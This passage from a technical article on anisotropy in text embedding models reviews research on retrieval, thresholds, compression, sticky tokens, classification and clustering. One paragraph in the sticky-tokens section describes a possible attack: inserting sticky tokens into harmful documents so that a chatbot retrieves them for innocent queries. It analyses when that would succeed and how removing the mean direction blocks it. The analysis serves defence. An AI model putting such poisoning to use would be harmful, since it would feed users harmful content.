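| coCondenser | 36.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 32.3 |

The penalty lowered the average score for all three models. Much of the drop comes from Quora, where DPR's score fell from 80 to 10, but a smaller drop remains when Quora is excluded. A single penalty strength may also have been a poor fit for some models and datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that every increase in isotropy is harmful.

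Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty spreading passages in all directions without regard to the queries, which can move a passage into the region where another passage's queries lie. With coCondenser, the share of passages that ranked first for their own query fell from 21.7 to 20.1 percent on the test collections. Kim and colleagues also trained versions that moved passages towards automatically generated queries, and this raised the three averages by 0.3 to 0.8 points over normal training.

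Their paper also discusses a stronger reason to want isotropy, which is that some vectors can never rank first. Among the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0), the last never has the highest dot product with any query, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Kim and colleagues scored passages by dot product and estimated that 10 percent of MS MARCO passages would not rank first even if the query had the same vector as the passage. This can't happen to distinct embeddings of length one, because each has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with every other. For most current embedding models, even extreme anisotropy therefore doesn't make a document impossible to retrieve.

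### Fixed thresholds and duplicate detection

Many applications need a yes-or-no decision instead of a ranking. A chatbot may have to detect when its documents contain no answer, and a data-cleaning tool may delete one text from every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A threshold that works for one model can fail badly for another.

Chen and colleagues embedded each item in each model's vocabulary as a separate text and measured the cosines between them. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many pairs would exceed a threshold of 0.8, assuming the cosines are normally distributed, which is roughly true for most of the models.

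| Model | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.20 | 0.107 | practically none |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.53 | 0.067 | 0.002% |
| e5-base | 0.74 | 0.040 | 8% |
| gte-large | 0.78 | 0.022 | 17% |

A tool that treats a cosine of 0.8 as a sign of duplication would work differently with gte-large than with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The simplest remedy is to set the threshold separately for each model. For example, a threshold four standard deviations above the average cosine would be 0.63 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.87 for gte-large. If all texts had the same component along the mean direction, removing that direction would have no further benefit, because every threshold used before removal would have an exact equivalent afterward.

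In practice, queries differ in this component. Ranking compares documents for one query at a time, so a larger value of a mostly raises all their scores together. But a fixed threshold applies to scores from different queries. For a document with b = 0.85, the first term is 0.765 for a query with a = 0.90 and 0.68 for one with a = 0.80, so documents pass the same threshold more easily for the first query. R2 can remove this difference, but recalibrating the threshold can't.

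In the thread *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, one user warns that gte-large's scores can rank documents but are not a strong indication of whether a document is relevant. Another asks why nobody calibrates the scores as probabilities. Calibration would correct their average level, but not the differences between queries. In another Hugging Face thread, *Rank and scores*, a user searching a collection of mathematical definitions got high scores even for unrelated queries, and setting a threshold didn't seem to help. This is only one report, and the cause could also be that the model is poor at measuring relevance in that subject.

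Benchmark results suggest that a high average cosine doesn't prevent good duplicate detection. SprintDuplicateQuestions ranks all question pairs in a single list and tests whether duplicates score above other pairs, so it rewards scores that are comparable across questions. In Chen and colleagues' results, e5-base, with an average cosine of 0.74, scored 94.2 out of 100, while all-mpnet-base-v2, with an average cosine of 0.19, scored 90.2. The models differ in many other ways, but e5-base separates most duplicates from other pairs within its narrow range of cosines.

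### Hashing and low-precision storage

Large search systems often compress embeddings to save memory. How much the shared direction matters then depends on the method.

One form of hashing draws random planes through the origin and stores one bit per plane to record which side the embedding is on. On average, two embeddings at an angle θ differ in a fraction θ/180° of their bits. Unrelated texts differ in half of their bits if their embeddings are at right angles, but in only 24 percent if the mean embedding has a norm of 0.85. The following calculation compares the unrelated texts in the second case with a matching pair whose components perpendicular to the mean direction have a cosine of 0.8.

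| Embeddings | Bits that differ, unrelated pair | Bits that differ, matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original, mean norm 0.85 | 24% | 11% |
| Mean direction removed | 50% | 20% |

Because each bit is random, a smaller gap takes more bits to detect. With the original embeddings, the system would need about three times as many bits to distinguish the two pairs equally well. Centring the embeddings before hashing avoids most of this increase.

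A simpler method keeps only the sign of each coordinate. If the mean vector of multilingual-e5-large-instruct had entries of equal size, each would be 1.6 times as large as the coordinate's standard deviation. About 95 percent of texts would then have the same sign in any given coordinate, so most bits would carry little information about the text. Real mean vectors have entries of different sizes, so some bits are more informative than this and others less.

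Storing each coordinate as one of 256 levels should do much less harm. If each coordinate has its own range, that range moves with the mean. If all coordinates share one range, it has to be wider, but with 256 levels the rounding errors are usually still small. The exception is a model such as XLM-R, where one very large coordinate stretches the shared range.

Adding a constant to every similarity score can also matter because of rounding, as it does for the output scores of language models. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart between 0.5 and 1, but only 0.0002 apart near 0.05. The three E5 scores in karmiq's comparison spanned only about six steps of 0.004. In a large collection, many documents would round to the same score. Computing the final similarities with 32-bit numbers avoids these ties.

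### Sticky tokens

A shared direction may also make embeddings easier to disrupt with sticky tokens, which, when inserted, pull the similarity of two texts towards the model's average. Chen and colleagues searched for these tokens by inserting each candidate up to eight times at the start of a text, at the end or at random positions. About 7 percent of the sticky tokens they found are special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and 22 percent contain characters outside the standard English alphabet.

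To measure the damage, they lengthened benchmark texts by 10 percent with sticky tokens. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives retrieval scores on SciFact and on NFCorpus, a medical collection. Each cell lists the scores for unchanged text, text with ordinary tokens added, and text with sticky tokens added, in that order.

| Model | Average cosine | SciFact | NFCorpus |
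|---|---|---|---|
| instructor-base | 0.84 | 57.9 / 57.7 / 43.5 | 30.8 / 29.8 / 23.1 |
| sentence-t5-base | about 0.8 | 45.8 / 44.6 / 26.8 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 13.7 |
| e5-base | 0.74 | 71.9 / 71.4 / 71.0 | 37.1 / 37.2 / 37.0 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.53 | 73.8 / 72.9 / 73.7 | 36.8 / 37.2 / 37.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.26 | 79.6 / 79.7 / 72.6 | 40.3 / 40.6 / 34.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.19 | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.8 | 33.3 / 33.2 / 33.2 |

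In sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens cut the NFCorpus score by more than half, while ordinary tokens barely changed it. Most of the other models in the table lost little or nothing. Across 30 retrieval and clustering comparisons with five models, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points more than ordinary tokens did, but sentence-t5-base alone accounts for 71 percent of that difference.

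Chen and colleagues conjecture that anisotropy makes sticky tokens possible, because the tokens pull a text towards a focal point in the embedding space. The similarities in sentence-t5-base are compatible with this. Its mean embedding has a norm of 0.84, so a text exactly in the mean direction would have an average cosine of 0.84 with other texts, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary unrelated text. Sticky tokens move the similarity to about 0.8, between the two.

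Across models, though, the damage doesn't follow the degree of anisotropy. The scores of e5-base hardly changed despite its high average cosine, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct lost 6 to 7 points even though its average cosine is much lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust, but gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct lost those points despite its size. They also found that the inserted tokens receive unusually large attention weights in the middle layers of sentence-t5-base, which may be a more direct cause of the damage.

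They also warn that an attacker could add sticky tokens to harmful documents so that a chatbot retrieves them for innocent questions, but they did not test such an attack. The score formula shows when it could work. A document exactly in the mean direction has b = 1 and no perpendicular part, so its score equals the query's component, a. In a model with a mean norm of m, it would outrank every typical document whose perpendicular part has a cosine with the query's below m/(1 + m), which is 0.46 for a norm of 0.85 and 0.16 for a norm of 0.19. Such a document would outrank nearly all irrelevant documents for any query, but not the most relevant documents. Projecting out the mean direction would remove this advantage, because the document shares no other component with every query.

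## Does anisotropy harm classification, clustering and similarity scoring?

A large mean vector does little harm in any of these tasks. A linear classifier can cancel it, it doesn't affect clustering by distance, and it mostly preserves the order of similarity scores. Removing the mean direction still improves classification slightly in most models, possibly because this also lengthens what is left of each embedding. Variance concentrated in a few directions matters more, and whether it helps or hurts depends on what those directions represent.

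### A linear classifier absorbs any shift

A text classifier assigns each text a label, such as "positive" or "negative". The simplest kind that works on embeddings is linear. It learns a weight vector w_k and a number b_k, the intercept, for each class k, and picks the class with the highest score:

s_k = w_k · e + b_k

Writing the embedding e as μ + ẽ gives

s_k = w_k · ẽ + (b_k + w_k · μ)

The part in brackets is the same for every text, so a classifier for centred embeddings can use the same weights, take b_k + w_k · μ as its intercept, and produce the same scores. Centring therefore doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate two classes, however large the shared mean is.

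A linear classifier hardly needs an intercept when the embeddings have a large mean. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, nearly every text has a component of about 0.85 along the mean direction, so a weight along that direction adds almost the same amount to every score, as an intercept would. Centring the embeddings would remove this substitute for an intercept.

A shift also has no effect on methods that use straight-line distances, because e − e′ equals ẽ − ẽ′. One example is k-means, a common clustering method that assigns each text to the nearest of k cluster centres. A shift can change the results of methods that compare angles from the origin or that rescale the embeddings afterwards.

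### Small but consistent gains

R2, which projects out the mean direction and rescales embeddings to length one, improved classification in 29 of the 38 models that Ren and colleagues tested and worsened it in none. The other nine had t-statistics between −2 and 2. The result holds without the Snowflake models, which dominated the retrieval gains. R2 improved classification in 24 of the remaining 33 models, and the average t-statistic fell only from 3.31 to 3.25.

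Models with larger means benefited more consistently. The correlation between mean norm and a model's t-statistic was 0.72, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.86. However, the panel overrepresents models with large means, and only two of the 38 have a mean norm below 0.30. The count of 29 is therefore weak evidence about embedding models in general, and very few models support the correlation at small mean norms.

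The gains are also small. In the nine-condition comparison, R2 raised classification scores by 0.13 to 0.76 points for the four models with mean norms above 0.5. If the score is accuracy, a gain of 0.76 points means about eight more correct labels per 1,000 texts. Gains this small can still produce a large t-statistic because the benchmark has 323 classification tasks. An average gain of 0.13 points across them gives a t of 2 if the changes have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, but many come from the same few collections of contracts and chatbot conversations, so the t-statistics probably overstate the evidence.

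A model can also improve on average but get worse on particular tasks. Ren and colleagues counted unusually large gains and drops, defined as changes more than two standard deviations from a model's average change. On MTOPIntentClassification, 42 percent of the models had an unusually large gain and 3 percent had an unusually large drop. On the legal task TextualismToolDictionaries, the figures were 18 percent and 53 percent.

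### Could a weaker penalty explain the gains?

Although a classifier can cancel the mean by itself, removing the mean direction (R2) still helps, possibly because it also changes how strongly training restrains the classifier's weights.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, describe how MTEB, the predecessor of MMTEB, scores classification. It trains a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings of the training texts and tests it on others. For two classes with labels y of 1 and −1, logistic regression with a penalty on the weights minimizes

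½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · eᵢ + b)))

The first term penalizes long weight vectors, and C sets how strongly the training loss counts relative to this penalty. The intercept b is not penalized, so centring the embeddings leaves the best w unchanged.

Stretching the embeddings does change it. If every centred embedding becomes s times as long, the weights w/s give the same scores as w did before, and their penalty is smaller by a factor of s². Stretching by s therefore has the same effect as multiplying C by s². At a mean norm of 0.85, R2 stretches what remains of an embedding by a factor of about 1.9, equivalent to raising C from 1 to 3.6.

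This would produce a relationship with mean norm much like the one that Ren and colleagues found.

| Mean norm | Models | Average t, classification | Penalty weaker by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 2 | −0.25 | at most 1.1 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Above 0.75 | 20 | 3.9 | 2.3 to 3.8 |

A weaker penalty can raise accuracy by changing the direction of w. Under a very strong penalty, w points from the average of one class to the average of the other. With a weaker penalty, w can turn away from directions in which texts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to their labels. But when there are few training texts, a weaker penalty can also lead the classifier to fit noise, so stretching may not help on every task.

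This explanation is an inference from the formula, and it requires the benchmark to keep C fixed. According to the scikit-learn documentation, *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* penalizes squared weights, sets C = 1 and fits an intercept by default. If MMTEB uses these defaults, R2 weakens the penalty as described.

Two other results fit this explanation. In the nine-condition comparison, centring without rescaling gained almost nothing. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that centring alone is not enough, but by the shift argument, linear classifiers should gain little from centring alone whatever causes R2's gains. R2 also beat R1 on classification in only 23 of 38 models, compared with 35 on retrieval, as we might expect if the classification gains come from the rescaling that both share. A direct test would be to leave the embeddings unchanged and raise C to 3.6. If scores then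 rose as much as they do under R2, the mean direction would not have been harming classification.

### Does isotropy conflict with well-separated classes?

A shared mean doesn't change a linear classifier's best solution, but the distribution of variance around the mean could. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropic embeddings can't contain well-defined clusters, and that training a linear classifier therefore makes embeddings anisotropic. They measure isotropy with IsoScore, which ignores the mean, so their argument is not a reason to keep or remove a shared mean.

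They measure clusters with the silhouette score. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts with the same label, and b its average distance to the texts of the nearest other class. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score approaches 1 when each class shrinks to a point far from the others. Mickus and colleagues reason that a high score requires small distances within classes, whereas isotropy requires large distances between all points. They conclude that silhouette and isotropy can both reach their maximum only if no two texts share a label.

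That conclusion is too strong. IsoScore depends on the relative variance across directions, so doubling every distance doesn't change it. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the denominator responsible for this. In two dimensions, if three classes of equal size are each collapsed to a single point, and those points form an equilateral triangle, both the silhouette score and IsoScore are perfect.

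The conflict is real when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, as in most classification tasks. If k classes shrink to k points, those points span at most k − 1 dimensions, and IsoScore can't exceed

(k − 2) / (d − 1)

For the 384 dimensions of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, this limit is 0 with two classes, 0.003 with three and 0.20 with 77.

But a linear classifier can separate classes that haven't shrunk to points. Suppose two classes in 384 dimensions are round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 apart. A linear classifier would label 99.9 percent of the texts correctly. IsoScore would still be 0.83, but the silhouette score would be only 0.02, because a gap along one direction adds little to distances measured across all 384 dimensions. Isotropy therefore conflicts with tight clusters much more than with accurate classification.

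To test their argument, Mickus and colleagues trained linear classifiers and adjusted the embeddings at the same time. In one task, they optimized every entry of the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings of 10,662 items labelled as positive or negative. Over 1,000 training steps, the silhouette rose and IsoScore fell, with a correlation of −0.81 between them. The correlation was between −0.88 and −0.98 on three other tasks, and between −0.84 and −0.94 on eight further language tasks with three embedding models.

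The correlations show little more than the direction of the change, since any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions correlate strongly. The set-up also makes the result almost inevitable. Each text had its own freely adjustable vector, so training could pull together texts that share a label even if the labels were random. Mickus and colleagues tested no new texts, and they mention that encouraging isotropy might still help a model generalize by keeping its embeddings from depending too closely on one set of labels.

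Their argument does give a reason whitening can do harm. In the example with two round clouds, the direction that separates the classes has ten times the variance of any other, and whitening shrinks that variance to match the rest. A linear classifier without a penalty on its weights could undo this with larger weights, but distance-based clustering could not.

### Clustering

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, tested directly whether more isotropic embeddings produce better clusters. They embedded five collections of 2,225 to 12,000 documents, including BBC news stories and encyclopedia entries, with BERT and RoBERTa. For each model they used either the last layer or the average of all layers. They then clustered the embeddings in four versions:

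- unchanged
- reduced to ten dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA)
- reduced in the same way and whitened
- reduced to ten dimensions by UMAP, which tries to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours and can bend the space to do so

This gave 80 combinations of model, layer, collection and version. For each one, Ait-Saada and Nadif clustered the documents with ordinary k-means and spherical k-means, then measured how well the clusters matched the documents' true categories. Spherical k-means uses cosine similarity, so a shared direction should affect it most.

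Isotropy and cluster quality were practically unrelated, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.07 across several measures of each. Whitening made the embeddings much more isotropic and improved the clusters, but UMAP improved them further while usually making the embeddings less isotropic. In one example, the embeddings started with an isotropy of 0.50 and a clustering score of 0.20. One transformation raised isotropy to 0.88 and the score to 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised the score to 0.73. Averaging all layers also gave better clusters than using the last layer alone, despite lower isotropy.

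The results are good evidence that isotropy doesn't predict cluster quality, but weaker evidence that it has no effect, because the versions differ in much more than isotropy. The correlations also pool five collections, some of which are harder to cluster than others, and this could hide a relationship between isotropy and cluster quality within each collection.

Ait-Saada and Nadif measured isotropy with the average cosine and the partition-function ratio, both of which depend on where the origin lies. UMAP arranges points by their distances to one another, so its origin is arbitrary. Shifting a UMAP layout would change its measured isotropy without changing the result of ordinary k-means. Their PCA formula, as written, doesn't subtract the mean, so it would keep the mean direction and drop most of the others. This could explain why PCA lowered isotropy without making the clusters worse.

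Removing the mean direction has mixed effects on clustering in embedding models. If we again count only unusually large changes, R2 helped 21 percent of the models and hurt 3 percent on BigPatentClustering, but helped 16 percent and hurt 29 percent on SpanishNewsClustering.

### Embeddings that change shape with the task

Some embedding models accept an instruction, so the same text can have a different embedding for each task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano used this to test whether the isotropy of a model's embeddings changes with the task. They embedded 10,000 passages from English Wikipedia with prompts for classification, clustering, search and similarity, and computed IsoScore for each prompt. The table gives the average score for each type of prompt.

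| Model | Classification | Clustering | Search queries | Search passages | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| E5-mistral | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.140 |
| nomic | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.213 |

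All five models produced less isotropic embeddings for classification and clustering than for search and similarity. The difference was often around tenfold in the three models built on large language models, but much smaller in nomic, whose prompts are short fixed prefixes such as "classification:".

Tsukagoshi and Sasano found a similar pattern in the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data locally occupy. Their method compares each text's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In D dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/D, so the two neighbours are almost equally far away when D is large. For gte-Qwen2, whose embeddings have 3,584 entries, the estimate was 11 with clustering prompts, 22 with classification prompts and 38 with similarity prompts.

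Embeddings for classification were also highly redundant. Tsukagoshi and Sasano repeated the tests using only the first part of each embedding. With two entries, gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.3 on five classification tasks, slightly more than the 75.7 that E5-large reached with all 1,024. gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points on clustering when cut to 128 entries, and about 1.5 points on search when cut to 512. E5-large, which has no task-specific instructions, lost about 13 points on clustering when cut to 128 entries.

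Four of the five classification tasks have only two classes, which a single direction can be enough to separate, so the two numbers are less surprising. A prompt that asks for a text's sentiment may lead the model to represent mainly sentiment, whereas search requires many finer distinctions. This fits the idea that tasks with few classes favour concentrated variance. Tsukagoshi and Sasano leave open what causes the differences, and they didn't test whether classification would be less accurate with more isotropic embeddings of the same texts.

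The classification prompt that Ren and colleagues tried also raised the mean norm of multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a change that IsoScore doesn't measure. A prompt can thus strengthen both forms of anisotropy at once, and a model can still classify well when both are present.

### Similarity scores and the mean

Tests of semantic similarity, like retrieval tests, usually depend only on the order of the scores, so the shared direction matters only if texts differ in their components along it. This direction adds a·b to each pair's score, where a and b are the two texts' components. In retrieval, a is the same for every document compared with a given query, but in a similarity test both components vary from pair to pair. If the embeddings of multilingual-e5-large-instruct were spread evenly around their mean, a·b would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, enough to reorder pairs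 with close scores but few others.

The benchmark results fit this modest role. Ren and colleagues grouped similarity tests with clustering and other tasks that are neither retrieval nor classification. In this group, R2 improved 12 models and left 26 about the same. Without the Snowflake models, it improved 7 of 33. One multilingual similarity test, STS17, stood out because half of the models had unusually large gains on it and none had unusually large drops.

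Raw BERT embeddings score poorly on similarity tests, and researchers have often blamed anisotropy. Fuster Baggetto and Fresno questioned this explanation in *Is anisotropy really the cause of BERT embeddings not being semantic?* (2022). Ren and colleagues describe two possibilities in this debate: anisotropy may cause the poor scores, or it may be a symptom of other biases, such as those related to token frequency and punctuation. Scores improve when frequent tokens, subwords and punctuation are left out of the average, which at least partly supports the second possibility. Ait-Saada and Nadif also cite Ding and colleagues (2022), who found that making transformers more isotropic did not improve performance on tasks such as summarization and sentence similarity, and sometimes harmed it.

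### When another metric beats cosine

If anisotropy distorts cosine similarity, a different way of comparing vectors might do better. Parupudi compared 19 metrics on 19 encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs. One was a rank-based metric, which replaces each entry of a vector with its rank within that vector and then correlates the ranks. To show how this metric can disagree with cosine, the table compares u = (10, 1, 2, 3) with two other vectors.

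| Compared with u | Cosine | Rank-based metric |
|---|---|---|
| v = (4, 1, 2, 3) | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| w = (10, 3, 2, 1) | 0.96 | 0.2 |

Cosine similarity is higher for w than for v because w matches u in the one large entry, although w's other three entries are in reverse order. The rank-based metric counts the large entry only as the highest of four, so it rates v as more similar to u. Metrics that add up absolute differences, such as Manhattan distance, also limit the influence of large entries because they don't square the differences.

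Parupudi split the encoders by the share of variance in their most variable coordinate. That share was above 1 percent in nine of them, mostly language models without embedding training. On these nine, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation, and the rank-based metric alone beat it by 0.053. On the other ten, the best alternative gained 0.001. Across all 19 encoders, the share of variance correlated with the gain at 0.95, or 0.91 without the extreme case of GPT-2.

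A high average cosine is no reason to replace cosine with another metric, because the gain depends on how concentrated the variance is, not on how large the mean is. E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B (0.70 compared with 0.57), but its variance is well spread, and it belongs to the group of models for which other metrics offer practically no improvement over cosine. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top coordinate holds 15 percent of the variance, and the best alternative gains 0.067 over cosine.

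Parupudi then removed the ten directions of highest variance from each encoder. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine's average rank correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other metrics' advantage over cosine shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10 percent. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions seem to contain useful information.

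These figures also give a rough idea of how much anisotropy contributes to the poor similarity scores of models like BERT, which belongs to the first group. The second group averaged 0.602 with unmodified embeddings, so removing the ten dominant directions closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. The rest must come from something else, most likely what a model learns about meaning during embedding training.
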